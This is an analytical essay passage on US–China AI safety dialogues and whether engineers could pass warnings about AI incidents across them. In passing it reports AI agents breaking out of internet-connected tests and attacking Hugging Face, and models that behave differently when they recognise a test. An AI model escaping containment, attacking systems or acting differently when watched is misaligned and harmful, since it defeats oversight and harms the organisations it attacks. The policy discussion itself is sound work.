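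David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former American officials who take part in the dialogue, discussed it on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said it rests on mutual interest, since the two governments don't trust each other. He thought its value was in exploring ideas that governments could later deny or adopt, because serving officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study. He did not think private experts could ever claim better access than official negotiators. Hass added that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and then one makes a lot of progress. People who organise dialogues for a living have an interest in saying this, but it also fits the record of the American and Russian weapons scientists.

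### Credit for the nuclear statement

Private dialogue may have contributed to one agreement between the American and Chinese governments. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society still described this in 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and national security for five years by the time of the Lima meeting. However, Hass and Edelman don't mention the statement in their podcast, which is a reason to doubt the group's role, since it would have been their best answer to sceptics.

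The American government had also been working on the issue directly. In 2022 it committed to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. Someone who worked on the issue under Biden recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Washington pushed hard to get AI onto the two leaders' agenda. Beijing, unhappy about export controls, was unreceptive at first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the subject with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. On this account, Beijing changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to show leadership and that agreeing had little downside.

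The nuclear statement fits that explanation well. It is one sentence long and required no inspections or changes to China's arsenal.

An American who took part in a separate private dialogue on military AI gave an opposing account. Speaking anonymously, the participant told a reporter in May 2024 that AI probably would not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 without private talks. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to become comfortable recommending it to their leaders. Both sources were praising their own work, but both could be right, since former officials in the private talks regularly briefed their old colleagues.

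The Lima statement probably depended on official pressure and could probably have happened without private talks. At most, the private talks made it easier for Chinese officials to agree, which is close to what Rani concluded about Pugwash and the missile treaty. There is also some evidence against crediting private talks with more influence. Hass calls the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, and an agenda should have been one of the easier things for it to help settle.

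### Green-Land, Blue-Land and a dead pilot

While the officials were in Geneva, the military AI group was meeting in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* doesn't name the meeting's organiser or funder. The Americans included an anonymous former senior official and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop describes the participants from both countries as influential experts with close ties to government.

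The group began discussing AI in about 2018 and used invented cases to get past general principles. In one case, involving the fictional countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country that fired had to show that it had not meant to and that an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants quickly recognised that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship.

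This scenario adds a death to the port case, and the result is discouraging. The account comes from one American's memory of a role-play, so it is weak evidence of what a real government would do. But the participants had chosen to spend years talking to each other, and even they did not think that saying "it was an accident" would work without preparation.

The group therefore turned to what each side could do in advance. It had already worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it moved on to standards for testing them, which the Americans hoped to finish in Thailand. The Americans also wanted standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other run the investigation, so China would need a reason to trust an American inquiry to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed. An AI company could partly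 address the same problem by publishing in advance who will investigate if one of its agents gets loose. METR's examination of the OpenAI incident is a possible model, although Chinese officials might distrust METR because it is also American.

Shanahan found that the group's two sides had been misunderstanding each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print. The Chinese might say "platform" for what the Americans called a "system". On another occasion, a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level, and the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable. The Chinese official asked what harm that would do and suggested, "One dead American?" The former senior official thought it might have been a joke.

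### Companies in Geneva, scientists everywhere

In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, which mainly mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to increase funding for safety research.

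The governments knew about these meetings, although the press called them secret. One attendee told the Financial Times that the organisers had briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The briefings gave the companies the kind of political cover that Mikhailov and Watkins gave the weapons laboratories, at least for two meetings.

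The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings for senior scientists. China Focus lists five sessions since October 2023, in Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

American and Chinese AI experts meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. These cover copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its own developers. The Venice statement that September came closer to a warning system by calling on national safety authorities to prepare jointly for emergencies, with incident reporting and agreed tripwires.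 The Shanghai session of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

These statements list the events that should alarm an engineer, and scientists from both countries have signed them, so they are a good starting point for the shared warning signs that Kelly, Beall and Elmgren took to China in April 2026. However, they don't identify anyone for the engineer to contact. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the line on cyberattacks described the general danger, but the signatories had no duty to act.

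Researchers also write together and read each other's work. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of priorities for safety research, has 88 signatories from 11 countries. Concordia AI has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Concordia's database shows Chinese safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought many of them closely resembled Western papers. He also heard of a big Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American safety discussions and report on them every day.

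Published research may be the most important channel for dangers that develop slowly. If an American laboratory published a paper showing that a common training method made models hide their faults, Chinese developers would probably know within a day or so, without a phone call. American companies may not be following Chinese work as closely. Labenz points out that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's premier university. Americans might take much longer to notice a similar warning published by a Chinese researcher.

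### What thirteen people thought feasible

In a survey published shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate the feasibility and value of twelve possible topics for official talks between the two governments, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that the talks would make meaningful progress on a topic, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Seven of the respondents were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in private dialogues.

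The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The officials, however, rated only two topics above 50% feasibility, presumably the middle of the scale. These were nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The private participants were more hopeful about almost every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics scored highest: misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

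The exact figures deserve little weight. Kimmel found all the officials and some of the others through professional contacts, and the rest through referrals. With only seven officials, one person changing a 2 to a 4 would raise their average by almost 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Each group also has an obvious bias. The officials remember the dialogues that China cancelled, and people who spend weeks on private talks presumably believe that talks can work.

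The survey also asked about governments, so the officials' pessimism is poor evidence about whether engineers could exchange information. If anything, one of the officials' two choices, closing weaknesses in open-source software, is encouraging. Chen Zhaojun helped do this when he emailed Apache about Log4j, and the recipient of such a warning can test it without trusting the sender.

### Could any of these contacts carry a warning?

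| Contact | Western side | Chinese side | Link to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Former officials and scholars | Scholars, mainly around Tsinghua | Participants' own contacts |
| Military AI dialogue | Retired officers and former officials | Experts close to government | Pentagon briefings before and after |
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere | Tsinghua and state-backed institutions | Organisers briefed three governments |
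| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists | Senior scientists | Some participants advise their governments |
| Concordia AI's visit, October 2026 | OpenAI staff | Concordia AI staff | None reported |

Working engineers from American companies took part in two of these contacts, but it isn't clear that engineers from the big Chinese companies took part in any. The closest to an exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models and co-hosted the scientists' 2025 session.

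The closest thing to contact between developers in 2026 seems to have been a visit by Concordia AI. In October its delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, and it also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. These details come from *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a Politico report. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

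Researchers with friends at DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably have put those questions to them rather than to a third party, though the researchers may have had such friends and wanted another opinion. But there seems to be no public report of safety staff from an American and a Chinese frontier developer meeting directly in 2026. They may have met privately, since both would have good reasons to keep quiet while Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models and Beijing restricts its engineers' travel. Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, says opportunities for direct contact between researchers have become increasingly limited.

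Even American competitors find this kind of cooperation difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the same city, and no export rule stops them from talking. They tested each other's models in 2025, but *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that early in 2026 they only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models.

Even with the staff directory of a big Chinese AI company, a California engineer wouldn't have an obvious person to contact. Alvin Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese frontier companies generally treat safety as complying with rules, which mostly cover information security and forbidden content. He found loss of control largely absent from the companies' priorities. Someone with "safety" in their job title might therefore spend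 the day keeping politically sensitive answers out of a chatbot and not know what to do about an escaped agent. The better contact might be whoever runs the company's security desk or its training computers.

Some of those engineers are wary of the people who would contact them. In September, Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek that had gone viral in China, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, so he is the sort of engineer a technical warning would need to reach. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone cheaply, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. This is one man's post, and he objects to the companies' power, so he might still believe an American engineer who sent him a log file.

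Nobody has publicly reported a warning about an AI incident passing through any of these contacts. The nearest case came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described this to the UN Security Council in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xiao, who names the model's maker as the Chinese company Z.ai, offers the episode as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails. It's a slightly awkward example, because the defenders needed only the model's file and didn't have to talk to anyone at Z.ai.

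Contacts might also have helped when China's national vulnerability database publicly identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A flaw that lets outsiders in may be deliberate or a mistake. An Alibaba engineer who knew one at Anthropic could at least have asked which it was and judged whether the technical answer made sense.

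### Who the officials listen to

Several of the Chinese participants belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi may reflect the group's influence, but they also suspect the government backs it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

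According to the essay in China Focus, on the American side private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the dialogues, while think tanks that focus on competition with China do most of the briefing of Congress, and few people move between the two. The military group is a partial exception because its members used to work at the Pentagon. The former senior official assumed that someone at each meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to get their message across and a report straight through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

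The existing contacts are therefore lopsided. At the 2023 Geneva meetings, American company staff, who have the logs, met Chinese academics, who know officials. That would suit the port case quite well, because the California engineer could call a Tsinghua professor, who could call a ministry. There is no obvious route in the opposite case. If an agent from a Chinese company got into an American port, the engineers who understood it would probably never have attended a dialogue, and the American professors whom the Chinese academics know would have trouble finding an official to listen.

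### Names, forms and drills

Xiao's main practical suggestion is for the relevant agencies to name emergency contact points for AI, as a first step towards fuller crisis arrangements. She also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and safe places for experts to talk, online or in third countries, where researchers need not fear that taking part will limit their future travel. Her contact points would connect officials, but companies could copy the idea. Each might name two people who know its AI agents and security logs. An organisation that both sides already deal with, such as Concordia AI, could keep the list and call the contacts every few months to check that they answer. Its staff in Beijing would face the same secrecy laws as the friend in Shanghai, so it would be safer for them to pass on names than messages.

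American company heads have proposed broader cooperation. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then building ways to verify them, and finally creating a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Amodei's order makes sense for treaties, but alerts could come first, because recipients can check some warnings without government verification.

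A shared format for reports has support on both sides. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard a proposal for a common incident classification and reporting format, with agreed thresholds for urgency. Its supporters argued that the two countries don't need the same laws if they have a way to translate between them. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies settled on rules and signals for ships and aircraft operating close together. The navies remained enemies but met every year to review what had gone wrong.

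The form would need plain wording. A Chinese regulator could take "safety incident" to mean a banned political answer, while an American engineer could take it to mean an escaped agent. A line such as "the system took actions outside the test that its developers did not intend" is longer but harder to misread. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary would help with translation.

Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested steps that engineers could start on with little permission. At an event in Washington in October, Chan proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to examine models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that an agent cannot escape. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*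 (2026) reports both proposals. Containment methods are fairly safe to share, and all the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July began with a test that was connected to the internet.

Exercises would teach more than forms. Engineers and former officials from both countries could play the port case, as the military group played Green-Land and Blue-Land. One team would write the warning from invented company logs. The other would have two hours to respond, using the port's records and answering to a suspicious superior. In some rounds the organisers could secretly make the intrusion a deliberate attack and the warning a cover story. A dozen rounds would give the players some idea of how often honest and false warnings convince people. The updating rule in the last section used invented numbers for both. The results would make the channel look somewhat better than it is, because the players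 would know that nobody's job or safety was at stake.

Many Americans doubt that these contacts are wise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. Kimmel reports a wider complaint that China draws out talks to delay decisions and uses words such as "controllable" differently. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

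Lewis's objection is compatible with a shared form and a phone list, which are very modest standards. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, also want a limited exchange of technical practices, with experts taking part alongside senior officials. McGuire's objection is harder to meet, because the pressure he recommends would probably also make Chinese engineers less willing, or less able, to respond to a warning. Bad faith in negotiations matters less here, since an engineer who sends a warning isn't asking Beijing to concede anything.

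The Chinese people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to keep its word. Several said that if Washington cared about safety it would sell them more chips, because companies short of computing power cut corners on testing. Others may see American safety proposals as a way to hold China back. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the official dialogue would become substantive only after the two sides had built trust. In May, Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

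Graylin sets out the sceptics' argument that Beijing gives up little with each offer while Washington could lose a lot. He thinks they are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences, because a shared vocabulary for incidents would be better than none and requires no trust. He worries more that the United States has neither the people to run such an arrangement nor the political support to keep it going.

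Chan also thought it mattered a great deal to have a "green light from the top in China". The 2023 Geneva organisers evidently agreed, since they briefed Chinese officials first. Few engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek would put their names on a list for foreigners without a sign that their government approved. American companies could name their own contacts now, without waiting for that sign, so that a Chinese engineer who later decided to take the risk would know whom to call.
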